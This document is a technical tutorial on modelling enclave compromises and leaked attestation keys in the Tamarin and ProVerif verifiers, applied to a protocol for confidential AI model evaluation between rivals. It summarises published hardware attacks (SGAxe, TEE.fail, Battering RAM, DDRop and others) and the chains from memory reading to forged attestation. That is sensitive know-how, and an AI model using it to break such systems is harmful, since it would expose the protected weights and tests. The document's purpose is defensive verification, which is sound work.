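# Modeling Compromised Enclaves and Leaked Attestation Keys in Protocol Verifiers

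## The evaluation protocol, the enclave and the two verifiers

A protocol verifier, such as Tamarin or ProVerif, is a program that takes a description of a cryptographic protocol and a guarantee the protocol should give, then searches for a way an attacker could break that guarantee. Researchers have used such tools on the protocols behind secure web browsing, 5G and the Signal messenger, and some have since applied them to enclaves. An enclave is a program, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the machine's owner and operating system.

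One proposed use of enclaves is testing AI models when the parties involved distrust each other. Suppose a developer has trained a model and a rival has written a set of secret test questions. The developer will not hand over the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the rival will not hand over the questions because the developer could then train the model to answer them. If both load their secrets into an enclave that neither can look into, the enclave can run the test and release only the score.

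All of this depends on the enclave, and attackers have broken enclaves. We therefore want to use a verifier to check which security properties of such a protocol still hold after a particular hardware guarantee fails. This requires a protocol, a description of the hardware's guarantees, and a language, supported by the tools, that can express both.

### What an enclave can prove

Intel's SGX shields part of a single process. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield whole virtual machines, which makes it easier to move ordinary software inside but puts an entire operating system within the trusted boundary. In each case the processor enforces the isolation, even against the operating system and the hypervisor (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). The host (whoever operates and physically holds the machine) still starts and stops the enclave,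 carries its network traffic and stores its files.

A remote party cannot see any of this, so it relies on a signed statement from the machine. The processor hashes the code and initial data that go into the enclave, and this hash, called the measurement, identifies the program. The machine also holds a signing key, called the attestation key, which the chip maker has certified. The evidence, which Intel calls a quote, is a statement signed with that key that gives a measurement and a short data field the enclave chose.

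Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023), in *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, strip Intel's scheme down to its essentials. Each machine shares a secret with Intel from manufacture and uses it to authenticate itself to Intel's certification service. The service signs a certificate over the public half of the attestation key and an identifier for the machine. The attestation key sits in a special "quoting" enclave on the same machine. An ordinary enclave calls a processor instruction that produces a local report of its measurement and chosen data; the quoting enclave checks the report and signs the evidence. (Intel's full scheme has a longer chain of certificates, which Antonino and colleagues flatten into one.)

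The receiver checks that the chip maker's root key signed the certificate, that the certified key signed the evidence, and that the measurement and the data field match the expected values. Antonino and colleagues leave it optional to also check that the receiver recognises the machine's identifier. Without that check, the receiver accepts evidence from any genuine machine, including one in the attacker's possession.

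The data field makes evidence useful for more than identification. If the enclave generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key there, a remote party learns that the private key, called the channel key, belongs to a program with that measurement, and can encrypt secrets to that program. Evidence does not establish that the program is good, so the parties have to read the source code, build it themselves and compare the measurement.

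An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so any data it will need later must be encrypted and stored on the host. The processor derives the sealing key for this encryption from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that an SGX developer can tie this key to the exact program or to every program from the same signer. Sealing proves that stored data is authentic, but not that it is recent. A host performs a rollback when it restarts an enclave from an old but authentic copy of its stored state.

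### Attestable Audits, a real design

At the University of Cambridge, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system of this kind. An optional first step shrinks the model inside an enclave and publishes evidence that the small version came from the large one. The audit is the second step:

1. The enclave boots, generates a key pair and publishes evidence over the public key.
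2. The developer and the auditor each check the evidence against a program they trust. The developer then encrypts the model to that key, and the auditor encrypts the audit code and the dataset.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, so that hostile code in either input cannot tamper with the enclave's own logic.
4. It publishes one aggregate result, together with a second piece of evidence covering hashes of the model and the audit, and shuts down.

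In a third step, another enclave loads the model, stops if its hash differs from that of the audited model, and returns each answer to the user with evidence that links it to the audit result.

Step 4 contains a discrepancy that a verifier would catch. According to the paper's text, the second piece of evidence binds the result to the two hashes, but in the pseudocode the call that produces this evidence takes the hashes but not the result. The omission is presumably shorthand, but a model that followed the pseudocode literally would let anyone on the network replace the published result.

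The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the enclave version scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave at 21.7 times the cost of the GPU, but these prices give a ratio of about 48 for the enclave and 21.7 for the ordinary cores.

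Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, and it has since shrunk. NVIDIA's GPUs can now join the protected computation, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of the encrypted link between processor and GPU at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Speed is no longer much of an argument against such a system, but the need to trust the hardware still is.

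Schnabl and colleagues consider attackers who control the network, and attackers with privileged and physical access to the machine who can use memory snapshots, rollbacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). The enclave's isolation and memory encryption defend against the second group, so everyone involved must trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon. The same audit could run on several makes of enclave, and each reader could choose which evidence to believe. This protects integrity better but puts secrecy at more risk because, they write, "a single broken TEE can leak the sensitive data" (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an enclave). Their listings omit replay prevention and key rotation.

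### The worked protocol

The worked protocol below keeps the basic structure of that audit step and adds nonces (random numbers used once, to show that a message is fresh) and a limit on the number of runs. A developer holds weights *w* and an evaluator holds tests *t*. Both have reviewed the evaluation program and know its measurement *m* and the chip maker's root public key. The program contains both parties' public signing keys, so the measurement covers them too.

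1. The developer sends the enclave a fresh nonce *a*, and the evaluator sends a fresh nonce *b*.
2. The enclave generates a channel key *ck* with public half pk(*ck*). It sends pk(*ck*), both nonces, the machine's certificate, and evidence giving *m* and the hash of pk(*ck*), *a* and *b*.
3. Each party makes the three checks above, looking for its own nonce under the hash.
4. The developer encrypts *w* to pk(*ck*), and the evaluator encrypts *t* to it. Each signs its ciphertext together with the two nonces.
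5. The enclave checks the signatures, decrypts, and opens the sealed counter of remaining runs. If the counter is at zero it stops. Otherwise it seals the counter again, one lower, computes the score *s* from *w* and *t*, and signs *a*, *b* and *s* with *ck*.
6. Each party checks that signature against the pk(*ck*) it saw in the evidence, and accepts *s*.

Step 4 needs signatures because anyone can encrypt to a public key. Without them, an attacker on the network could submit their own tests, and both parties would accept a score for an evaluation that neither had requested. Using one key pair for both decrypting and signing keeps the model small. A real system would use two pairs and include both public keys in the hash.

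Two omissions are deliberate. First, the signed score includes only the nonces and no input commitments, which are hashes that fix which weights and tests went in. Attestable Audits has such hashes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) goes further. Its enclave signs a digest of the model at startup, a commitment to the private inputs before the computation, and finally a statement linking the model, inputs, system prompt and output. Each of these includes a nonce from the verifier. Second, the parties skip the optional check on the machine's identifier and accept any genuine machine.

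Another difference is that the enclave signs the result with a key in its own memory, whereas the Cambridge design uses the attestation key to sign the final statement. Signing with the in-memory key takes fewer resources, but anyone who reads the memory can sign scores.

The counter matters where software answers requests automatically. A careful party could keep count without it, since both parties send their inputs again for every run. The runs need counting because each score reveals a little about the weights and the tests, and enough scores may reveal a lot.

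### How the verifiers see a protocol

Both tools work in the symbolic, or Dolev-Yao, model. Messages are terms such as aenc(*w*, pk(*ck*)), which means *w* encrypted under the public key pk(*ck*), and the attacker can compute only with the operations the model lists. It can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages, but it cannot guess keys, and it can decrypt or sign only with the necessary key. ProVerif's developer, Blanchet, contrasts this with the computational model, where messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any probabilistic algorithm. The computational model is closer to reality but much harder to automate.

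Tamarin represents the state of the world as a multiset of facts, which rules rewrite. A rule can fire when the facts on its left are present, and it adds the facts on its right. Action facts, written between the two sides, don't change the state but are recorded in the trace of the run. Tamarin Prover's *Model Specification using Rules* lists three built-in facts: Fr supplies a fresh random value, Out sends a message and In receives one. Because the attacker controls the network, Out gives the attacker the message and In accepts whatever message the attacker supplies.

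An ordinary fact is linear, meaning that a rule which uses it removes it. A fact marked with an exclamation mark is persistent, so it is never removed. A certificate is naturally persistent, but a run counter has to be linear so that once a rule replaces "two left" with "one left", no later rule can use the old value.

Here is a complete protocol in this style, adapted from Tamarin Prover's *Initial Example*. A client encrypts a fresh key to a server, and the server confirms by returning the key's hash.

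```
rule Make_server_key:
  [ Fr(~sk) ]
  -->
  [ !Priv($S, ~sk), !Pub($S, pk(~sk)), Out(pk(~sk)) ]

rule Client_sends:
  [ Fr(~k), !Pub($S, pkS) ]
  --[ Sent(~k) ]->
  [ Waiting($S, ~k), Out(aenc(~k, pkS)) ]

rule Server_answers:
  [ !Priv($S, ~sk), In(aenc(k, pk(~sk))) ]
  --[ Answered($S, k) ]->
  [ Out(h(k)) ]

rule Client_finishes:
  [ Waiting(S, k), In(h(k)) ]
  --[ Finished(S, k) ]->
  [ ]

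lemma key_stays_secret:
  "All k #i. Sent(k)@i ==> not (Ex #j. K(k)@j)"
```

The lemma states the property to be proved, which is that for every key *k* and time *i*, if a client sent *k* at *i*, then there is no time *j* at which the attacker knows *k*. To prove it, Tamarin assumes the opposite and works backwards to find which rules could have produced a trace where the attacker knows *k*. If every path ends in a contradiction, the lemma holds, and if one does not, that path is an attack. The manual's version also has a rule that leaks a server's private key to the attacker. Its secrecy lemma makes an exception for that case, and Tamarin proves the lemma in five steps.

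A lemma can also hold only because the modelled protocol never finishes, so modellers add a lemma stating that some complete run exists. The search for a proof may also never finish, because the general problem is undecidable. Antonino and colleagues had to write their own guidance for the search before it terminated on their enclave model.

ProVerif describes each participant as a process, a small program that sends and receives on channels. The same protocol, without the declarations of the cryptography and the main process, looks like this:

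```
let client(pkS: pkey) =
  new k: bitstring;
  out(c, aenc(k, pkS));
  in(c, =h(k));
  event finished(k).

let server(skS: skey) =
  in(c, x: bitstring);
  let k = adec(x, skS) in
  event answered(k);
  out(c, h(k)).

query k: bitstring; event(finished(k)) ==> event(answered(k)).
```

Events serve the same purpose as Tamarin's action facts. The query checks that whenever a client finishes with key *k*, a server has already answered with *k*. It holds because only the server can decrypt the ciphertext and so produce the hash. A separate query checks secrecy, meaning whether the attacker can obtain a given term. The first query also has an injective form, which requires a separate earlier event for each later one. The manual, *ProVerif 2.05* (Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a customer who starts one payment and should not pay twice.

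ProVerif translates the processes into Horn clauses, which are if-then statements about what the attacker can learn, and searches for a derivation of the forbidden conclusion. Because the translation is approximate, a derivation may be a false attack, but if ProVerif also reconstructs a full trace, the attack is real. Jangid and colleagues chose Tamarin for their work on enclave state partly because ProVerif can report false attacks and partly because Tamarin handles changing shared state. The run counter in the worked protocol is this kind of state, while the other parts suit either tool.

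Enclave measurements are hard to model faithfully in both verifiers. A measurement is the hash of a program, so a faithful model would have to treat the same program both as something that runs and as data to hash. Antonino and colleagues knew of no protocol verifier that could do this. They instead used a fixed constant for the trusted program's measurement and let the attacker obtain genuine evidence, with any data field, for every other measurement. In effect, the attacker writes every enclave program except the trusted one. The worked protocol uses the same approach.

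### Five properties of the worked protocol

The properties refer to a few action facts. DevSent(*w*) and EvalSent(*t*) mark when each party encrypts its secret in step 4. Scored(*p*, *a*, *b*, *w*, *t*, *s*) marks when the agreed program, running in an enclave on machine *p*, computes *s* in step 5. Run(*p*) marks the same moment and is used to count runs. DevAccept and EvalAccept mark step 6 and record the nonces, the party's own input and the score.

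```
weight secrecy:
  All w #i. DevSent(w)@i ==> not (Ex #j. K(w)@j)

test secrecy:
  All t #i. EvalSent(t)@i ==> not (Ex #j. K(t)@j)

result integrity (and likewise for EvalAccept):
  All a b w s #i. DevAccept(a,b,w,s)@i ==>
    Ex p x y #j. Scored(p,a,b,x,y,s)@j & #j < #i

agreement:
  All a b w t s u #i #j.
    DevAccept(a,b,w,s)@i & EvalAccept(a,b,t,u)@j ==>
      s = u & (Ex p #k. Scored(p,a,b,w,t,s)@k)

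run limit (for an allowance of one run):
  All p #i #j. Run(p)@i & Run(p)@j ==> #i = #j
```

Result integrity is deliberately weak. It requires only that the agreed program computed the accepted score in this session, whatever the inputs. Agreement also requires that both parties accepted the same score and that the inputs were the ones they sent. The run limit uses a uniqueness pattern from Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification*: if two runs appear on one machine's trace, they are the same run.

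The attacker controls the network and the host, and can run any other program in a genuine enclave. For weight secrecy it also plays the evaluator, and for test secrecy it plays the developer, because each party is the one most likely to spy on the other. Although the attacker controls the host, the baseline assumes that the host always returns the latest sealed counter and that the set-up step that seals the first counter happens only once per machine.

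With no compromise of the hardware, all five properties hold. This verdict, like every other on the worked protocol, comes from reasoning by hand, not from running either tool. The developer encrypts *w* only to a channel key that appears in evidence bearing measurement *m*. Only a certified attestation key can have signed that evidence, and the program with measurement *m* never reveals its channel key, so only the enclave can decrypt *w*. The same reasoning applies to *t*. Result integrity holds because only the enclave can sign a score with the channel key. Agreement holds because each party uses its nonce once, and so sends its input to only one enclave, and an enclave must receive signed inputs from both parties for the same pair of nonces before it produces a score. Each enclave produces only one score, and the counter is linear, which prevents a second run.

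Secrecy here means that the attacker cannot derive the whole of *w* or *t*, though it may still learn something about them. The Tamarin manual gives an example where the attacker cannot compute a hidden value but can tell which of two values a ciphertext contains, by encrypting the one it knows and comparing. Both tools can test for this stronger kind of secrecy, called observational equivalence, but even that would not be enough for an evaluation, because the score is supposed to depend on the secrets. The symbolic model treats the score as a function that nobody can invert, so it doesn't cover what a rival could infer from a hundred real scores.

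The run limit applies to each machine separately, because each chip derives its own sealing key and so keeps its own counter. The parties accept any genuine machine, so an attacker who owns ten can get ten times the allowed runs without breaking anything, as long as both parties keep answering.

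## What attackers have obtained from real enclaves

The baseline verdict on the worked protocol assumed that the hardware works as specified. Researchers have broken that assumption many times since 2018, and a useful model has to be able to grant an attacker whatever they obtained. Their gains come down to five abilities, and each would damage the worked protocol in a different place:

- Reading memory: the attacker sees the channel key, the weights, the tests and anything else the enclave holds at that moment.
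- Altering memory: the attacker changes the enclave's code or data while it runs, and so can choose the score.
- Holding the attestation key: the attacker can sign evidence for any measurement and any data field, on any computer.
- Holding the sealing key: the attacker can open the enclave's stored files, edit them and seal them again. In the worked protocol, the run counter is such a file.
- Replaying old data: the attacker gives the enclave an earlier, authentic copy of something it once wrote.

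An attacker who gains one of these often gets others from it.

### Foreshadow and SGAxe

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that software on an Intel machine could read the entire memory of an SGX enclave. The attack needed no physical access and no bug in the enclave's program, and it worked even when the enclave was not running. It could not change enclave memory. But the researchers could also read Intel's own enclaves, and they took the sealing key and then the machine's attestation key from the quoting enclave. With the attestation key, they forged evidence that Intel's attestation service accepted. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) called this a "cascading set of compromises" that began with a flaw in confidentiality alone.

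Intel responded with updates to its processors' microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. In 2020, *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues) completed the same chain on a machine with every available fix installed. It started from CacheOut, an earlier attack that can read enclave memory but not modify it. CacheOut requires no special equipment, only root access to the operating system, which a host always has.

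Attackers could get at the attestation key because of how Intel stored it. During set-up, a companion enclave from Intel obtains the key, seals it and gives the sealed file to the operating system, so that the quoting enclave can recover the key after a restart. Both enclaves must be able to open the file, so Intel ties the sealing key to its own identity as signer rather than to one exact program. A malicious host therefore has the encrypted attestation key on its own disk and needs only the sealing key to decrypt it.

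Van Schaik and colleagues read that sealing key out of Intel's genuine quoting enclave. The enclave erases the key right after use, so they had little time to read it, but over five runs they recovered 84% of the relevant bytes on average. Those bytes contain enough redundancy that a laptop could work out the full key within seconds. The researchers then used the key to decrypt the stored file and obtain the attestation key.

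To test the stolen key, the attackers forged evidence whose measurement field contained the sentence "This enclave should not be trusted". Intel's server returned the status OK. They also used the key on a second computer, which had been failing attestation because of a flaw in its graphics unit, and Intel's server then misidentified it as the first machine.

The hardware flaw itself only let the attackers read data. They read the sealing key and used it to obtain the attestation key. The sealing key also gave them some influence over computation, because they could edit a sealed file, and an enclave that loaded it would then compute with their data.

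A verifier will find this chain only if the model includes each step. The worked protocol has no separate quoting enclave and models the attestation key as belonging to the machine. If a modeller exposes only the evaluation enclave's memory, the attacker never gets that key. To represent SGAxe, the modeller has to give the attacker the key as well.

### Attacks on server memory

Foreshadow and SGAxe worked on desktop and laptop processors, where SGX encrypted memory in a way that also let the processor detect changed or outdated contents. *Poster*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues of their attack on newer machines, explains that this changed when enclaves moved to servers. To raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, Intel switched to a simpler scheme with no protection against tampering or replay. The new scheme is also deterministic, so the same data at the same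 address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this determinism as a major cause of two of the attacks below, TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

The attackers place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. They also control the machine's operating system.

WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap in September 2025, against SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, they needed under $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes to extract a key that let them forge attestation evidence. A month later, the group extended the work to DDR5 memory and Intel TDX with TEE.fail, at the same cost and in about 15 minutes.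 Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup cost around $170,000.

With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies attestation keys in Intel's full scheme, which let them make attestation keys of their own. The worked protocol flattens the certificate chain, so there this amounts to a leaked attestation key. The machine had Intel's best status, "UpToDate", at the time.

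This kind of reading is narrower than Foreshadow's. A listener recognises repeated ciphertexts, so it can learn values that come from a small set of possibilities but can't copy out all of memory. Cryptographic keys are vulnerable because some signing code looks up entries in a small table, in an order that depends on the key. On AMD's SEV-SNP, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a protected virtual machine. They also passed off evidence from another computer's GPU as their own. On a blockchain network called SECRET, they took an application's private key directly from its enclave, without needing the attestation key. An attacker may therefore obtain only the channel key, and a model should be able to grant that key alone.

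Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that actively redirects memory addresses. The researchers say this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). On SGX, it let them read and write protected memory at will, and Intel accepts that an attacker can then obtain the attestation keys. The attack also affects SEV-SNP, but it works only with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven puts the cost of the hardware at under 50 euros.

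DDR5 blocks the address trick, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another way to tamper with DDR5 memory. An attacker can install a board made from $159 in parts within minutes and do everything else in software. The board drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading the old contents as if they were current. By itself, this only allows replay. On Intel TDX, however, the researchers used it to keep old data in place where the trusted firmware should have written a new table of memory addresses, which let a virtual machine under their control write to any location in memory.

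The attackers' next options depended on how the owner had configured TDX. In the default mode, they corrupted another virtual machine's settings until it switched into debug mode, copied out its memory, and restored the settings, so the victim kept running and its evidence did not change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. A stronger optional mode, which adds cryptographic integrity checks, prevents this. But in either mode, they could start their own virtual machine and overwrite its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. The genuine TDX firmware then reported the false measurement as true.

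In the worked protocol, the stronger mode keeps the attacker out of an honest enclave, but it doesn't stop the developer and evaluator from sending their secrets to a rogue virtual machine. They decide where to send them by looking at evidence, so they will encrypt the weights and tests to a rogue virtual machine that presents measurement *m*.

A false measurement from a genuine machine also gives an attacker less than a stolen attestation key. The attacker needs that machine in its compromised state every time it wants new evidence, whereas with the key it can sign evidence on any computer, even after someone has removed the interposer or scrapped the server. A model should therefore represent the two as different attacker capabilities.

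Replay also covers two different situations. DDRop replays working memory, which requires special hardware. Replaying a stored file requires only a copy of the disk, which the host controls. Van Schaik and colleagues describe how the messaging app Signal dealt with this in a service that limits guesses at a user's password. Signal kept the count of remaining attempts in the memory of several enclaves, because an attacker could reset a count stored on disk by restoring an old copy. The worked protocol's run counter can be reset in the same way if we no longer assume that the host cooperates.

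### Attacks without an interposer

Attackers do not always need physical access to current servers either. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack on SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host that controls the machine's boot firmware could read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge evidence, with a 100% success rate. AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists only a possible loss of integrity, although the researchers had also shown how to decrypt a virtual machine's memory.

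*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes a more limited leak. Academic and Google researchers found that a malicious host could infer data from a TDX virtual machine by watching its use of shared processor resources, such as the cache, when the program's memory accesses depend on its secrets. For example, an evaluation program makes such accesses when it looks up the words of a secret question in a table.

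The table separates what each attack gave its authors first from what they, or others with the same access, could derive from it.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | First gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software on the machine | None | Reading memory | Sealing key, then attestation key |
| SGAxe (2020) | Root | None | Reading memory | Sealing key, then attestation key |
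| WireTap (2025) | Physical, plus operating system | Under $1,000 | Reading predictable data | Key for forging evidence |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, plus operating system | Under €50 | Corrupting and replaying encrypted memory | On SGX: reading and altering at will, then attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus operating system | Under $1,000 | Reading predictable data | On Intel: key that certifies attestation keys. On AMD: single signing keys |
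| Fabricked (2026) | Boot firmware and hypervisor | None | Reading and altering memory | False evidence |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical, plus system software | $159 | Replaying memory | On TDX: altering memory, then reading it (default mode only); false measurement |

The abilities have no fixed order of strength. In SGAxe, attackers gained everything else through the ability to read, while in DDRop they gained that ability last. A model with a single switch from "secure" to "broken" can't represent these differences, and would give a listener who has one key the same power as a host who controls the whole computation.

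### Why one key matters beyond its machine

Certificates make a stolen attestation key so useful to an attacker. Evidence signed with the key passes all three of the parties' checks in the worked protocol, wherever the attacker produces it. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that a remote party can tell a genuine enclave from a simulator with no protection only by the attestation key.

Intel's older scheme used group signatures to protect privacy, which could make a stolen key more damaging. In its anonymous mode, a receiver could confirm that some chip in the group had signed, but could not tell which one or link two signatures to each other. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore pose as any of the millions of chips in its group. Van Schaik and colleagues apply this to Town Crier, a service that feeds web data to blockchain contracts and that planned to guard against a broken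 enclave by consulting several. If those enclaves sign anonymously, an attacker with one key can pose as all of them and win every vote. By default, Intel recommended the scheme's linkable mode, which let a receiver notice repeated use of the same key.

Newer Intel evidence includes a chip identifier, which helps only a receiver who knows which identifiers to expect. *Physical integrity* gives the example of Google's cloud, where Google does not sign the evidence from a TDX machine. Google publishes its firmware, so anyone can run it on a server at home and produce evidence that looks the same.

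The chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft. It can also patch the flaw and let receivers reject machines without the patch, which worked in principle for Foreshadow and SGAxe but was slow. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, found that motherboard vendors took about 52 days after a flaw's publication to offer updates for half of their products. Some services could not turn so many customers away. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. No such update exists for the physical attacks, because microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works.

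### The position of Intel and AMD

Both companies answer that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's reason is that it never promised its server encryption would stop them. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cites a paper it published in 2021 and says the scheme offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. It therefore did not plan to list either attack in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025). It did recommend the stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop has since shown that a host can forge its own virtual machine's measurement even with that mode enabled.

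AMD likewise points to its published threat model. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces none for Battering RAM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop. A firmware update could help, however, against another physical attack, which targeted the security processor inside AMD's chips. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company called that attack out of scope too but released fixes anyway.

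The companies' responses to software attacks vary. AMD registered Fabricked as a vulnerability and issued updates. Intel left it to developers of the software inside the virtual machine to defend against TDXRay, which they can do by avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who trusts a cloud company's building but worries about other tenants or an intruder with an administrator's password. Large data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, so an outsider can't walk in and attach a circuit board to a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that vendors and cloud companies offer enclaves as protection even from the cloud provider. They mention technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. Chuang and colleagues add that many blockchain projects use enclaves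 so that nobody has to trust the operator.

### When a rival is the host

In an evaluation between rivals, the host may be one of the two parties. A developer might run the machine itself to keep its weights in the building, and it would then want the evaluator's tests and a good score. It would control the operating system and boot firmware, and it could open the case at any time with no guard to stop it. An evaluator acting as host would have the same opportunities and would want the developer's weights. A company that trains AI models can afford a $159 board, and lack of expertise wouldn't stop it because the DDRop team has published its designs and firmware.

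Neither Intel nor AMD claims to protect against such a host, which is a reason to include physical compromise when modeling this arrangement. A proof that leaves it out would cover attackers on the network and in other virtual machines, but not the host, which has the strongest motive and the easiest access.

A neutral cloud company as host comes closer to the conditions the vendors assume, since a rival would need an insider or a court order to reach the machine. But the worked protocol loses that advantage because it accepts any genuine machine. The rival can buy its own server, extract the key without time pressure and answer in place of the cloud's enclave. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says owners can show which platforms are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold. To follow this advice, the developer and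 the evaluator would have to restore the check on the machine's identifier and would need a reliable list of the machines in the guarded building.

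## Writing a compromise into the model

In a model that follows the worked protocol's specification, only the machine has its attestation key, so a proof of weight secrecy from that model does not cover attacks such as SGAxe or TEE.fail. To cover them, the modeller adds a leak rule, a step that gives the attacker a secret or an ability and records that it did so. The security property can then refer to that record in an exception clause, which lists the compromises under which the property may fail.

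### Leak rules in Tamarin and ProVerif

Here is a leak rule for the attestation key in Tamarin, together with the rule that creates the key:

```
rule Make_machine:
  [ Fr(~p), Fr(~atk), !Root(rk) ]
  --[ Made(~p, ~atk) ]->
  [ !AttKey(~p, ~atk),
    Out(<~p, pk(~atk), sign(<~p, pk(~atk)>, rk)>) ]

rule Leak_attestation_key:
  [ !AttKey(p, atk) ]
  --[ LeakAtt(p) ]->
  [ Out(atk) ]
```

Make_machine creates a machine with identifier *p* and an attestation key, and publishes a certificate signed with the chip maker's root key *rk*. Leak_attestation_key looks up the attestation key, sends it to the attacker and records LeakAtt(*p*). Because AttKey is persistent, the machine keeps its key and works as before, so the developer and the evaluator do not notice the leak.

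The leak rule is optional. Tamarin searches over all traces, including those where no key leaks and those where several machines' keys leak in the middle of a run, so the modeller doesn't have to guess when a leak would do the most damage.

In ProVerif, the leak is a small process:

```
let leak(p: host, atk: sskey) =
  event leakAtt(p);
  out(c, atk).

(* in the main process, once for each machine *)
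!( new p: host; new atk: sskey;
   out(c, (p, spk(atk), sign((p, spk(atk)), rk)));
   ( !enclave(p, atk) | leak(p, atk) ) )
```

The vertical bar runs the leak in parallel with the machine's enclaves, so the leak may happen at any time or never. The event has to come before the output. If the two lines were swapped, the attacker could have the key before the event happened, and ProVerif would report an attack that the exception clause was meant to excuse. Blanchet's *Automatic Cryptographic Protocol Verifier User Manual* advises putting at least one message output after any event on the right of a query's arrow. Tamarin avoids the problem because its rule records the leak and sends the key in a single step.

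A leak rule can also grant an ability while the key stays where it is. This rule represents the false measurements from DDRop:

```
rule False_evidence:
  [ !AttKey(p, atk), In(<m, d>) ]
  --[ Forged(p, m, d) ]->
  [ Out(sign(<m, d>, atk)) ]
```

The attacker supplies a measurement *m* and a data field *d*, and the machine signs them. Each forgery leaves its own entry in the trace, so an exception clause can refer to the exact piece of evidence the developer accepted. A key leak, by contrast, leaves one LeakAtt event, after which the attacker can privately make any number of forgeries.

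### Weight secrecy with three different exceptions

To say anything about a particular machine, the model must record which one the developer used. The certificate contains the machine's identifier, so the developer's rule can record DevSent(*p*, *w*) in place of DevSent(*w*), even though the developer does not check *p*. Weight secrecy can then take any of these forms:

```
lemma weights_no_exception:
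  "All p w #i. DevSent(p,w)@i ==>
     not (Ex #j. K(w)@j)"

lemma weights_unless_any_leak:
  "All p w #i. DevSent(p,w)@i ==>
     not (Ex #j. K(w)@j)
     | (Ex q #r. LeakAtt(q)@r)"

lemma weights_unless_this_machine_before:
  "All p w #i. DevSent(p,w)@i ==>
     not (Ex #j. K(w)@j)
     | (Ex #r. LeakAtt(p)@r & #r < #i)"
```

With the leak rule in the model, weights_no_exception is false. The attacker takes any machine's attestation key, makes its own channel key, and signs evidence that contains the trusted measurement, the right nonces and its own public key. The developer's checks all pass, and the developer encrypts the weights to the attacker. This version is still worth running because the attack trace confirms that the leak rule works and shows how the attacker uses the key.

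The lemma weights_unless_any_leak holds, but it only restates the baseline result from before the leak rule was added. It covers only traces in which no attestation key leaks anywhere, and the new rule has no effect in those traces. Researchers have been extracting attestation keys since 2018, so if the model's machines stand for every machine the chip maker has certified, the exception already applies in reality and the lemma gives developers no guarantee today.

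The version that names the machine guarantees that the weights stay secret when other machines' keys leak, and when this machine's key leaks after the developer has sent the weights. This can be argued by hand. The certificate ties *p* to one attestation key. If that key was still safe when the developer accepted the evidence, then the machine itself signed the evidence, and the public key in it belongs to the genuine program. An attacker who steals the attestation key later can sign new evidence but cannot decrypt the old ciphertext, which requires the channel key.

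The comparison #r < #i prevents later key thefts from excusing earlier failures. Without it, any failure would be excused if someone extracted the key from a scrapped server years later. Tamarin Prover uses the same comparison to define perfect forward secrecy, which means that messages sent before a compromise stay secret after it. The example in Tamarin's manual lacks this property because the sender encrypts directly to the recipient's long-term key, so an attacker can record the ciphertext, steal the key later and read the message. The worked protocol instead uses its long-term key only for signing.

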